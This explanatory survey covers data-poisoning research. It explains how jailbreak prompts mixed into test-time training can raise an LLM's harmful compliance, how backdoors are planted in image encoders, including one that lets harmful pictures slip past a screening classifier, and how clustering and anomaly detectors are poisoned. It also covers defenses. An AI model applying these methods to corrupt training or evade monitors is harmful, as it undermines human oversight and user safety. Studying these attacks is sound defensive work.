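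The researchers trained each of five small models from the Qwen and Llama families on competition math problems mixed with harmful requests, which made up 37.5% of the data. The requests came from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One collection, the Llama artifacts, specifically targets the largest of the five models. After training, the researchers measured how often each model complied with other requests from the same collection.

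A separate experiment mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of the harmful requests and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k added | WildJailbreak added | Llama artifacts added | Ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
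| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

Adding the harmful requests mostly made the models safer. Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies the model's already most common response to the added prompts, which was usually refusal.

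That doesn't fit every result. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the Llama artifacts before training and with none afterwards. The counting rule may explain why, because when an answer contained no number, the program used the answer's last word as the result. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ones. Suppose 17 of 64 answers are refusals with the same last word, and the other 47 comply but each end in a different word. The refusals win the vote with only 27% of the answers. Khattar and colleagues say this is why refusals gained so much more than compliance did. If they are right, the models became safer largely because of how a math program extracts answers from text, and a different program might have produced a different result.

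All 15 mixtures reduced the gains in math, so an attacker who only wanted to spoil the training would have succeeded every time. This happened even though the researchers trained for 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would see as many math problems as before. Without the added prompts, training raised the largest Llama model's math score from 6.5% to 14%. With the Llama artifacts mixed in, the score fell to zero. In eight of the 15 cases, the model ended up worse at math than before any training. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases whatever the problem, and one often replied that the answer was 0.

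The ordinary instructions instead raised harmful compliance in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points, and reduced the gains in math. Training on math alone had mostly left compliance unchanged. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary instructions rewards the model for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. An attacker who wants a less safe model may therefore do better with harmless prompts than with harmful ones, and a filter that looks for harmful prompts wouldn't catch the attack. A model could also become less safe this way by accident, since most of what people ask a chatbot is harmless.

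### Joining a harmful request to a math question

The researchers' strongest attack put a harmful request and a math question in the same prompt and asked the model to answer both. The vote counts only the math result. If the answers with the most common math result also tend to comply with the harmful request, training rewards that compliance too.

The effect on compliance depended heavily on which requests were used to build the training prompts. When the largest Llama model was trained on prompts built from the Llama artifacts, its compliance with JailbreakV-28k requests rose from about 1% to 45%, and its math accuracy fell to 3.3%. When it was trained on prompts built from JailbreakV-28k, compliance rose somewhat for the first 100 steps and then returned to its usual level. Prompts built from JailbreakV-28k made both Qwen models more compliant, but prompts built from the Llama artifacts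 didn't have that effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Combined prompts are useful to an attacker because they can get past a simple filter. The researchers gave no reward when the winning result wasn't a number. This worked against plain harmful requests in the smallest Qwen model, because a refusal or a harmful answer normally doesn't end in a number. It failed against the combined prompts in both Qwen models, because those answers contained one. Checking that the math is correct wouldn't be enough either, because an answer can solve the problem and still comply with the harmful request.

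This attack needs much more control than the 45% figure suggests. Every training prompt was a combined one, so the attacker controlled all the data, whereas Rando and Tramèr needed only 5% of comparisons to corrupt an assistant through its labels. Khattar and colleagues also trained without the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. The effect would probably be smaller for a company that used this constraint and whose other customers sent normal questions, but it's hard to say how much smaller without an experiment at lower rates of combined prompts.

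The result is also easier to detect than a backdoor. The combined prompts made the model worse at math and more compliant with harmful requests in general, so a developer running routine tests would probably notice.

### Image models that adapt during use

Image classifiers that adapt to their inputs were an earlier target. A classifier trained on clear photos may do badly on foggy ones, so test-time adaptation adjusts it to each new batch of photos without using labels. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that this lets one user's images change how another user's images are classified.

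Their attack exploits batch normalization, a step that many image models repeat in many layers. The model subtracts the batch average from each internal number and divides by the batch's spread. Suppose a batch has 200 images, and some internal number averages 0 across 190 of them. If the attacker's other ten images each give it a value of 4, the batch average becomes 0.2, and the normalized values for the other 190 images change. An attacker can search for images whose combined effect over many layers makes the model put a chosen photo in a chosen wrong class.

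With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time against six adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photos with added noise, blur or bad weather. On the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10-C, ten images succeeded about a quarter of the time, and 40 were needed to exceed 80%. The attack left the victim's photo unchanged. A model with fixed parameters and fixed averages classifies each photo separately, so this weakness comes entirely from the adaptation.

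But Wu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, who knew the model's current parameters and could see everyone else's images in the batch, which they suggest might require a malicious insider. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes both advantages. Its attacker knows only the original model, which may be public, and sees only the model's responses to the attacker's own images. The attacker trains a copy of the model on these responses and uses the copy to design the malicious images.

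Under these rules, a modified version of Wu and colleagues' attack did much less damage. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error rate on other users' images from 20% to 26% for a simple method called TENT, and from 16.5% to 17.7% for a more careful one called CoTTA. An attack that Su and colleagues designed for these conditions raised TENT's error rate to 74%, but CoTTA's to only 17.5%.

TENT trains the model to be more confident about every input, much like the confidence rewards for language models. CoTTA uses a slowly changing average of the model's past parameters, so no single batch can move it far. Su and colleagues also found that it helps to ignore images the model is unsure about, compare several altered versions of each image, and occasionally reset some of the parameters to their original values. These defenses might also work for language models, though ignoring uncertain cases would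 not prevent confident mistakes.

Image models are still at risk. Khattar and colleagues cite two further papers, by Park and colleagues (2024) and by Rifat and colleagues, in which small shares of malicious images still caused large drops in accuracy. Khattar and colleagues' own attack on language models meets Su and colleagues' conditions on what the attacker knows, since the attacker sees neither the current parameters nor other people's prompts. Su and colleagues also require that the attacker control only part of the input, but in this attack the combined prompts made up all of it.

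## How are self-supervised encoders poisoned when there are no labels to corrupt?

Attackers poison self-supervised encoders by choosing what appears together in the training data. Without labels, an encoder learns which examples are alike from pairs in the data, such as two crops of one photo or a photo and its caption. Anyone who can post a picture online may be able to supply a misleading pair. The damage can spread further than in the attacks on CCS or TTRL, because many systems may use the same encoder.

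### Matching pairs

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar lists of numbers to things that belong together and different lists to things that don't. SimCLR, a standard version for images, processes a batch of K pictures at a time:

1. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colors.
2. The encoder and a small extra network turn each of the 2K views into a list of numbers.
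3. Training pulls the two views of the same picture together and pushes each view away from the views of all the other pictures.

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, give the loss for a view i and its partner j as

loss = −log( exp( s(i, j) / τ ) / Σ exp( s(i, k) / τ ) ).

The sum runs over every view k in the batch except i. The similarity s is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The setting τ controls how sharply training separates the views.

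If the batch held only one other view, k, the loss would reduce to −log σ( (s(i, j) − s(i, k)) / τ ). This is the loss used to train a reward model, with similarities in place of scores and the partner in place of the preferred answer. It has the same weakness, because a false pair produces a larger gradient than a true pair the encoder has already learned, and the formula has no term that tests whether the pair belongs together.

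OpenAI's CLIP learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions instead of pairs of crops. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training pulls each image towards its own caption. The finished model can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying a picture without labeled examples, by checking whether the picture is closer to "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". Developers can also train a small classifier on the image encoder's output, using some labeled pictures.

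### Three pictures in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison this kind of model, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). Their attacker can add a few captioned images to the training data but cannot control how developers later use the encoder.

The simpler of their two attacks targets a single picture. The attacker picks a photo, perhaps of a dog, and a wrong class, such as basketball. The attacker then searches the training set for captions containing that word, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", and adds several copies of the dog photo to the set, each with a different one of these captions.

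The captions have to vary because training can bring a false pair together by moving either the photo's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the photo's. The attacker wants the first, since the second leaves the image encoder unharmed. If every copy of the photo had the same caption, training could easily move that one caption instead. When the captions differ, moving the one photo they share is simpler.

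Three poisoned copies of the chosen photo among the 3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset caused models to assign that photo to the chosen class 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. In a dataset of 15 million images, 15 copies succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure this, so the 40% figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

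Their second attack plants a backdoor by putting a small checkered patch on many different pictures and giving them all captions from the target class. With 300 such pictures, or 0.01% of the data, zero-shot classification put new pictures with the patch in the target class about half the time. The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture, and accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't fall measurably. In a poisoned encoder, pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures.

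More data gave little protection. The backdoor from 300 poisoned pictures was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000. With 75 poisoned pictures, the backdoor weakened only when the dataset held more than a million. This resembles Hillel and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned votes on a chatbot's answers mattered more than their share. Larger models were easier to corrupt. The attack always failed on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked on one with 5 million and always worked on one with 30 million.

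### Is a caption a label?

Carlini and Terzis argue that this kind of training makes poisoning more likely and more harmful, because nobody reviews the data. Labeling ImageNet, a dataset of pictures in 1,000 classes, cost an estimated several million dollars. Collecting captioned images from the web is far cheaper, but anyone can post images there. An attacker can get past automatic removal of duplicates by adding a little noise to each copy. Reviewing everything by hand would cancel the savings. An unreviewed dataset is surely easier to slip poisoned images into than a reviewed one. But the experiments measure only the harm that poisoned images do once they are in the dataset, so they can't show how often anyone would try to add them.

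One could object that the attack does corrupt labels. A caption is a person's description of one image, so captioning a dog photo "basketball" is much like mislabeling it. Zero-shot classification also uses captions in place of class names.

The objection is largely right, and it weakens one of the paper's comparisons. Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% poisoning rate with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed. But a clean-label attacker can't choose the label, while the attacker in their paper chooses both the picture and the caption. Plain mislabeling would be a closer comparison, and a large network can memorize a mislabeled picture too.

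The main thing CLIP's developers gave up was checking. Nobody asks two other people to caption the same photo and takes the majority answer, or tests the caption writer with photos from a trusted set. To find out what happens when there is no human judgment at all to corrupt, we have to look at encoders that learn from images alone.

### Two pictures side by side

The caption attack can't work on SimCLR, which uses no text, so Liu and colleagues exploit its random cropping instead. Their attacker wants a classifier to misclassify one particular picture, for example a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker joins that picture to one of a speed limit sign, side by side or one above the other, and posts the result online. When SimCLR crops the combined picture twice, one crop may show mostly the stop sign and the other mostly the speed limit sign. SimCLR treats both crops as views of the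 same picture, so it trains the encoder to represent the two signs similarly.

This doesn't have to happen often. If 60% of crops fall entirely within one half of the picture, split evenly between the two halves, the two crops land on opposite halves 0.6² / 2 = 18% of the time. Over 300 passes through the data, each poisoned picture would supply about 54 false pairs.

Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures, which was 500 for one dataset and 1,000 for another. They used correctly labeled pictures to train classifiers on top of the resulting encoders. In ten trials per task, the classifiers put the target picture in the class the attacker chose 40% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Accuracy on other pictures mostly changed by less than one percentage point. The attacker needed 50 pictures of the chosen class but no knowledge of the encoder's design, its loss function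 or the rest of its training data.

Each defense had a drawback. Training without random cropping cut the attack's success rate to 10%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from about 72% to 39% on one dataset. Splitting the data among 100 small encoders and taking a majority vote stopped the attack completely but left accuracy at 43%. Further training on clean pictures avoided this loss but required a large number of pictures known to be clean. Grouping similar pictures and deleting the most suspicious groups worked only until the attacker cropped the pictures before joining them.

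### Choosing pictures without knowing the classes

To plant a backdoor in an image-only encoder, an attacker needs to put the trigger on pictures that resemble one another, so that training connects the trigger with whatever those pictures have in common. Earlier attacks used class labels to find such pictures. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked what an attacker could do without labels. Their example is someone who runs an unofficial download site for a medical image collection and can alter the files, but lacks the expertise to label them.

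Their better method uses an existing encoder to compare all the pictures. If the attacker can alter M pictures, each picture x gets the score

score(x) = Σ s(x, its M nearest pictures) − Σ s(x, the next M nearest).

The score is highest for a picture at the center of a tight group with a clear gap around it. The attacker puts the trigger on the M pictures nearest to the highest-scoring picture. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 99.7% of the selected pictures belonged to a single class. The selection took about ten seconds on one graphics card.

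When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.6% of ImageNet-100, 74% of pictures with the trigger ended up in the same wrong class. The figure was 75% when they used the true labels to select pictures from that class, and only 1% when they selected pictures at random. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 6% of the pictures, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. If the classes are equal in size, both poisoning rates equal about 60% of the pictures in one class. An attacker would have to alter far more of the data than in the caption attack.

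The attacker also can't choose the target class. It is whichever class the tightest group belongs to. Retraining the whole encoder on labeled pictures weakened the backdoor but didn't always remove it. On ImageNet-100, its success rate fell from 74% to 25%.

So attackers can do without labels for the same reason developers can, because a good encoder already sorts pictures roughly by class.

### Making the encoder worse at everything

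Indiscriminate poisoning attacks the encoder's availability. The attacker may be someone who wants to stop companies from training on their photos. Older versions add faint noise to each picture, with a different pattern for each class, so that a classifier learns the noise instead of the picture's content.

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, found that contrastive learning resists such noise. One earlier attack lowered the accuracy of supervised training to 8.7%, but a classifier built on an encoder trained with SimCLR on the same pictures still reached 81.5%. This is evidence for dropping labels as a defense, at least during the first stage of training.

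The protection doesn't hold against noise designed for contrastive learning. He et al. optimized the noise so that the encoder could match two views of a picture by the noise alone. The encoder then did well on its training task but learned little about the pictures. With SimCLR, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 44.9%. MoCo and BYOL, which also use a slowly changing, averaged copy of the encoder, did better, at 55% and 57%. Slow averaging also protected CoTTA, one of the image classifiers that adapt during use.

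Those figures come from poisoning every picture. With half of them poisoned, SimCLR still reached 83.7%, and with a tenth, 88.6%. Leaving out that tenth would have given 89.2%, so poisoning those pictures did little more harm than removing them. A simple defense, which deletes a quarter of each picture's pixels at random and fills them in from the rest, restored accuracy to 86–88%. An attacker who controls a small part of a scraped dataset therefore has little to gain from this method.

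### A correct label that spreads

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The model guesses labels for the unlabeled examples and trains on its confident guesses, called pseudo-labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how to attack such a model without changing any of the original labels.

The attacker chooses a target picture x\* and a wrong class, and finds a correctly labeled picture x′ of that class in the training data. They then add a chain of unlabeled pictures that blend one into the other:

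x(α) = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x\*, with α running from 0 to 1.

The first picture in the chain is a copy of x′, so the model soon gives it the right label. The second looks almost the same, so the model gives it that label too. Once the model is confident enough (above 95% in one of the methods Carlini attacked), it trains on that guess, which makes it more confident about the next picture in the chain. Eventually the model gives x\* the same label, which is wrong for that picture.

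Carlini's formula for the best spacing places 62.5% of the pictures in the half of the chain closest to x′, the labeled end.

In many settings, poisoning 0.1% of the unlabeled data was enough, which is 50 pictures in a dataset of 50,000. Clean-label attacks on fully labeled data needed about 1%. This comparison is fairer than the one with captions, because neither attacker can set a label. But Carlini's attacker must know at least one labeled picture in the training data.

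More accurate methods were easier to poison, which makes sense, since they get their accuracy from spreading labels between similar pictures. Having people review the unlabeled pictures would defeat the purpose of leaving them unlabeled. Carlini instead proposed tracking how the model's predictions change during training. The prediction for a clean picture depends on many other pictures, while the prediction for a poisoned picture in the chain depends mostly on its neighbors.

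### Encoders that arrive corrupted

In the attacks so far, an honest developer unknowingly collects poisoned data and trains on it. An attacker can also train a corrupted encoder and publish it. This attacker controls the data, the training and the final parameters.

Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, describe a recent attack of this kind. A second network creates a separate, nearly invisible trigger δ for each picture x. If f is a clean encoder, f′ the corrupted one and z the typical output for the target class, the main part of the training maximizes

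average s( f′(x + δ), z ) + λ · average s( f′(x), f(x) ).

The first term moves pictures with a trigger to the target class. The second keeps f′ close to f on ordinary pictures, and λ sets the balance. Other terms keep the trigger faint and make the encoder's output for triggered pictures resemble its output for ordinary ones.

Across nine combinations of training data and later task, DSBA succeeded 93% to 99.7% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. The attack evaded five existing defenses. One of them, Beatrix, detected an older attack called BadEncoder with about 97% accuracy but did no better than chance on DSBA. The tests all used small images. Wang and colleagues note that the attack works only if customers accept an encoder from an untrusted source.

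A dishonest supplier could just as well plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on perfect labels, so DSBA isn't evidence about how removing labels affects security. Label-free training matters here mainly because it produces general-purpose encoders that many people download instead of training their own.

### Checking one encoder against others

Two defenses from 2026 look for pictures that a suspect encoder represents wrongly. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build on the finding that large encoders tend to group pictures similarly, even when different teams trained them in different ways. They train a small network on outputs from the suspect encoder and several trusted ones. The network gives a low score, or energy, when all the outputs come from the same picture, and a high one when the suspect encoder's output comes from a different picture. A picture of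 a dog with a trigger should get a high energy, because the suspect encoder represents it as a banana and the trusted ones represent it as a dog.

For an ideal energy function, they prove that

average energy of mismatches − average energy of matches ≥ I(suspect; trusted),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one set of outputs reveals about the other. The more the encoders normally agree, the easier it is to spot a mismatch. But the proof covers mismatches drawn at random. An attacker could look for a false output that disagrees as little as possible with the trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues tested the defense on more than ten attacks and report substantial gains over earlier ones.

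*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) needs only one trusted encoder. It trains an image generator to redraw a picture from the suspect encoder's output, then uses the trusted encoder to compare the redrawn picture with the original. If a picture of a dog is redrawn as a banana, the original probably contains a trigger.

DEFUSE was tested on seven attacks, four by data poisoners and three by suppliers. The detection score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for guessing in this test.

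| Attack | Attacker | Attack success | DEFUSE's detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | Data poisoner | 51% | 0.81 |
| CTRL | Data poisoner | 64% | 0.84 |
| BLTO | Data poisoner | 87% | 0.88 |
| CLIP Backdoor (Carlini and Terzis) | Data poisoner | 95% | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | Supplier | 84% | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | Supplier | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | Supplier | 89% | 0.90 |

Attackers who supplied the encoder usually did better than those who poisoned its training data, as expected given their greater control, but the encoders differed too much for a close comparison. DSBA was not among the seven attacks.

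The detection scores are better than they would be in practice, where few pictures contain a trigger. Against the CLIP backdoor, DEFUSE caught 98% of the infected pictures, and 92% of the pictures it flagged were infected. If half the test pictures were infected, as the score for guessing suggests, it wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean ones. With the same error rates but only 1% of pictures infected, about nine out of ten flagged pictures would be clean. When the researchers ran a test with 1% of the data infected, every defense failed except DEFUSE and one competitor, which worked only against the CLIP backdoor.

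In one test, adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures raised another defense's detection rate for poisoned pictures from 23% to 98%. A trusted set of pictures can therefore help even without labels.

DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious picture with a redrawn version. This cut the CLIP backdoor's success rate from 95% to 8%, but the model then classified only 22% of the redrawn pictures correctly. Such low accuracy may be acceptable for a system that can refuse to answer, but not for one that has to identify the picture.

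### An overseer on a poisoned encoder

Suppose a company screens uploaded pictures with a downloaded encoder f and a small classifier that scores each picture as w · f(x), where a high score means "harmful". Trusted staff label every picture used to train the classifier. If the encoder has a backdoor that gives a harmful picture x with the trigger nearly the same output as a harmless picture h, then

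| w · f(x) − w · f(h) | ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(x) − f(h)‖.

The right-hand side is small unless the weights w are very large, so the two pictures get almost the same score. Better labels don't help, because the classifier receives only the encoder's output, which is nearly the same for both pictures. Testing on ordinary pictures won't reveal the problem either.

An attacker can't choose the target class of a no-label backdoor, but that may not matter much if the goal is to get past an overseer. The attacker only needs the input to land in a harmless class, which it probably will if most classes are harmless.

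A second overseer built on the same encoder would probably miss the same pictures. Liu and colleagues attacked three tasks through one encoder and succeeded about as often on each task as when they attacked that task alone, though they had to poison 1% of the data for each. A second encoder from a different supplier is a better check, and both 2026 defenses depend on having one. It protects well against a dishonest supplier, who can't change other people's encoders. It may protect less well against someone who posts poisoned pictures online, because two honest developers who scrape the same websites could both collect them.

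## How can added data points steer clustering and anomaly detection?

Added points can pull a group's centre towards them, join two groups into one, or slowly change what a detector accepts as normal. Clustering has no labels to learn from, so it draws its boundaries from where the data lie. Anyone who can submit data can therefore influence those boundaries, a little with each point. Attackers don't have to poison the encoder that turns pictures into points, though they can, as Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) did in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*.

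### Thirty points near the boundary

K-means starts with a centre for each group. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose 100 points lie at 0 on a line, 100 lie at 10, and one item lies at 5.5. The item falls in the upper group, whose centre is then 9.96. The boundary is halfway between the two centres, at 4.98.

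An attacker now adds 30 points at 4.9. They join the lower group and move its centre from 0 to 30 × 4.9 / 130 = 1.13. The boundary moves to 5.54, and the item changes groups even though the attacker didn't alter it. If the algorithm used medians for centres instead of averages, the lower centre would stay at 0 and the item would stay in its original group.

The attacker chose 4.9 because an added point shifts its group's centre more the farther it lies from that centre, but a point beyond 4.98 would have been assigned to the other group. Larger groups also require more added points. With 1,000 points at each end, the attacker would need roughly ten times as many.

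### A bridge of six

Single-linkage clustering joins any two points that are closer together than a set distance, the cut-off, and groups all points connected by a chain of these joins. With the item at 5.5 left out and a cut-off of 1.5, adding six evenly spaced points merges the two groups, because the points divide the gap of 10 into seven steps of 1.43. Adding five would leave steps of 1.67, so the groups would stay separate.

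Six points would merge two groups of a million just as easily. A defender therefore learns very little from the poisoning rate here, because the number of points an attacker needs depends on how wide the gap is compared with the cut-off.

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into an attack, crediting bridging to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn. Their attacker knows the data and the algorithm but can only add points. At each step, it finds the shortest links between the current groups, considers a new point in the middle of each link, and adds the point that should change the clustering most.

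One of their tests used 475 malicious programs, described by six measurements of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The clean data formed about 9 groups. After the attacker added 25 points, or 5%, it formed 20 to 25. On 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, the damage began when the attacker added two images, or 0.2%. The number of groups jumped from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

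Bridges produce more groups because, after each added point, the researchers let the algorithm choose whichever cut-off gave the result closest to the clean clustering. A lower cut-off breaks the bridge, but it also splits any group whose own points are loosely spaced. Choosing the cut-off this way favors the defender, since a real system doesn't know the clean clustering.

The effect depended heavily on where the points were added. Points added at random did not change how the malware or the digits were grouped, because each point formed its own group.

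### Malware that has to stay malware

To add a chosen data point to a malware clustering, an attacker has to submit a program that produces it. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) deals with this problem in an attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that runs programs in a sealed environment, records what they do and groups those that behave alike. Malheur represents each program as a list of ones and zeros showing which actions it took.

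The attacker starts from a real malicious program and only adds actions, so the program still does its original harm. To bridge two groups, the attacker copies a program from the edge of one group and adds actions from its nearest neighbor in the other until the copy is about equally far from both.

On malware collected up to 2009, adding 2% more data points reduced 40 groups to 5, and adding 5% left a single group, so an analyst could not have used the result to tell which programs belong together. The bridges merged groups this time because the researchers had fixed the cut-off in advance on separate data.

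The attack worked less well on 657 programs from 2013 and never merged all the groups. Biggio and colleagues suggest this is because the newer data had fewer features for an attacker to change, but the drop from 85 to 78 is too small to explain much of the difference. They had also switched off a step that might have hindered the attack, in which Malheur works with a small set of typical programs instead of all of them.

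### Moving one point

An attacker who can't add data points may still be able to alter their own. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, showed that altering one item can move other items into a different cluster, an effect they call spill-over. One of their examples is a tool that uses clustering to find plagiarized Android apps. Someone who alters one copied app might get other copies past the tool as well.

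The attacker picks the item in one group that is closest to the other group's centre. They try many changes to it, rerun the clustering each time, and keep the change that disturbs the result most. A limit on the changes keeps the item from looking like an outlier.

In a set of 363 handwritten 1s and 4s, altering a single 4 made 24 images change groups. In a set of 354 handwritten 8s and 9s, altering one image made 21 images change groups. In two tests on another collection of digits, each with 400 images, altering one image made 11 images change groups in one test and 2 in the other.

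All these tests used Ward's method, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the two whose combination least increases the spread within groups. A small early change may therefore move a whole branch of the data into a different group. K-means was steadier, with two of 140 wheat seeds and five of 400 recorded hand postures changing groups, including the altered item in each case.

Arithmetic explains why. Taking an item x out of a group of n points with centre c moves the centre by

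(c − x) / (n − 1).

Adding one item at a distance of 5 from the centre of a group of 100 moves that centre by about 0.05. If the other centre doesn't move, the boundary moves by half that, so only items that were already almost on the boundary change sides. Chhabra and colleagues prove that such items can exist for k-means, but their proof doesn't show how many to expect.

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) noticed in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* that some of these altered images had pixels brighter than the format allows. When they forced the pixels back into range, the count fell from 24 images to 21 in one case and from 11 to 9 in the other.

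Their own attack needs no knowledge of the algorithm. The attacker sees the data, chooses which items to alter, and can submit altered versions to the clustering service and look at the result. The search works like breeding:

1. It starts with one random set of small changes.
2. It picks an earlier set, favoring those that did more damage, and mixes it with the latest one.
3. It changes a few values at random and submits the result.

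After 110 submissions, the attacker keeps the best set. On one pair of digits, spill-over had moved 2 images. This attack moved 12 by altering one image, and its largest change to any pixel was at most half as large as spill-over's.

The attack also worked against k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups points using a measure of how similar they are to one another. Using features from a neural network improved the clusters on clean pictures, but neither this nor running k-means 20 times and keeping the best result stopped the attack. Cinà and colleagues could also design the changes on one sample of clothing pictures and do damage on another. But in the clothing tests they altered up to 60% of the pictures in the targeted group, far more than most attackers could manage.

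### Dragging a centre over time

The simplest anomaly detector averages n normal examples to get a center and flags anything farther than a radius r from it. Because normal behavior changes, such detectors often keep updating the center with the points they accept. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can move the center by submitting points that the detector accepts.

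The best attack places each new point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the thing the attacker wants to get through. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves a little, and the edge moves with it. Let i be the number of attack points and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. The limit depends on the conditions:

- If the detector remembers everything, D is at most log(1 + i/n).
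- If it keeps a window of fixed size n, D reaches i/n.
- If it keeps a fixed window and the attacker supplies only a share ν of the incoming data, D never exceeds ν / (1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts.

When n is 1,000, an attacker needs more than 147,000 points to move the centre five radii in the first case, but only 5,000 in the second. In the third case, the attacker can't move it that far without supplying at least five sixths of the data.

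The third limit has a short derivation. Take the radius as 1 and the original centre as 0. Once the centre has reached D, the attacker's points land at D + 1, while honest ones still average 0. The centre stops moving when the average of the incoming data equals its own position:

ν(D + 1) + (1 − ν) · 0 = D, and so D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by about 0.053 radii and no farther.

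This requires honest data to keep arriving and to stay centred where they were. It also requires the detector to go on accepting all of them, which is unrealistic. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the accepted region, and the attacker's share of what the detector learns from goes up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of false alarms rises above α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The limit then becomes

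D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With ν at 15% and α at 0.5%, that is 0.182 radii instead of 0.176.

This is less reassuring if the attacker doesn't have to go far. In a test with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Generating 15% of the traffic is expensive on a busy website, but one script might be enough on a quiet internal server.

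### What robust methods cost

Each of these defenses has a drawback. A detector that keeps all its past data is hard for an attacker to shift, but it is just as slow to adapt to legitimate changes in behavior. Turning off learning when false alarms rise leaves the detector out of date, and an attacker who wants this could cause the false alarms on purpose.

Medians resist a minority of added points well. In the example on the line, the attacker would need 101 points at 4.9 instead of 30, because the median would move only when the added points outnumbered the group's own. The example slightly overstates this resistance, since all the honest points sit at exactly 0. If the lower group were spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 30 added points would move its median to about 0.39 and the boundary to near 5.2, which would still leave the item in the upper group. With no attacker,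 though, a median needs about 57% more bell-curve data than an average to be equally precise.

Replacing single linkage also helps. Biggio and colleagues thought that methods based on averages or density might resist poisoning better, but they didn't test this. A density rule might let a point extend a group only if at least five points, counting itself, lie within 1.5 of it. The six-point bridge then fails, but ten well-placed points can still join the groups. Chhabra and colleagues note that Crussell and Kegelmeyer published an attack on DBSCAN, a widely used density-based method, in 2015.

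Trimming discards the points farthest from any centre before computing the averages. In the k-means example, trimming 30 points removes exactly the 30 added ones, so the attack fails. But if the attacker adds 60, about half survive and the item changes groups as before. With no attack, trimming discards the item at 5.5 first and then 29 other honest points, even though unusual items are often the ones a security team most wants to keep.

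So the defender has to guess how much to trim, as with the budget K in Trim-K. *TraceGuard* (2026) tries to avoid this guess when filtering captioned images. It ranks the examples by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which examples to remove and how many.

Clustering can also filter out poisoned data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that uses k-means to find poisoned examples among recorded voice commands. As the number of clusters rose from 12 to 10,000, the filter removed a smaller share of the clean recordings, but also a smaller share of the poisoned ones.

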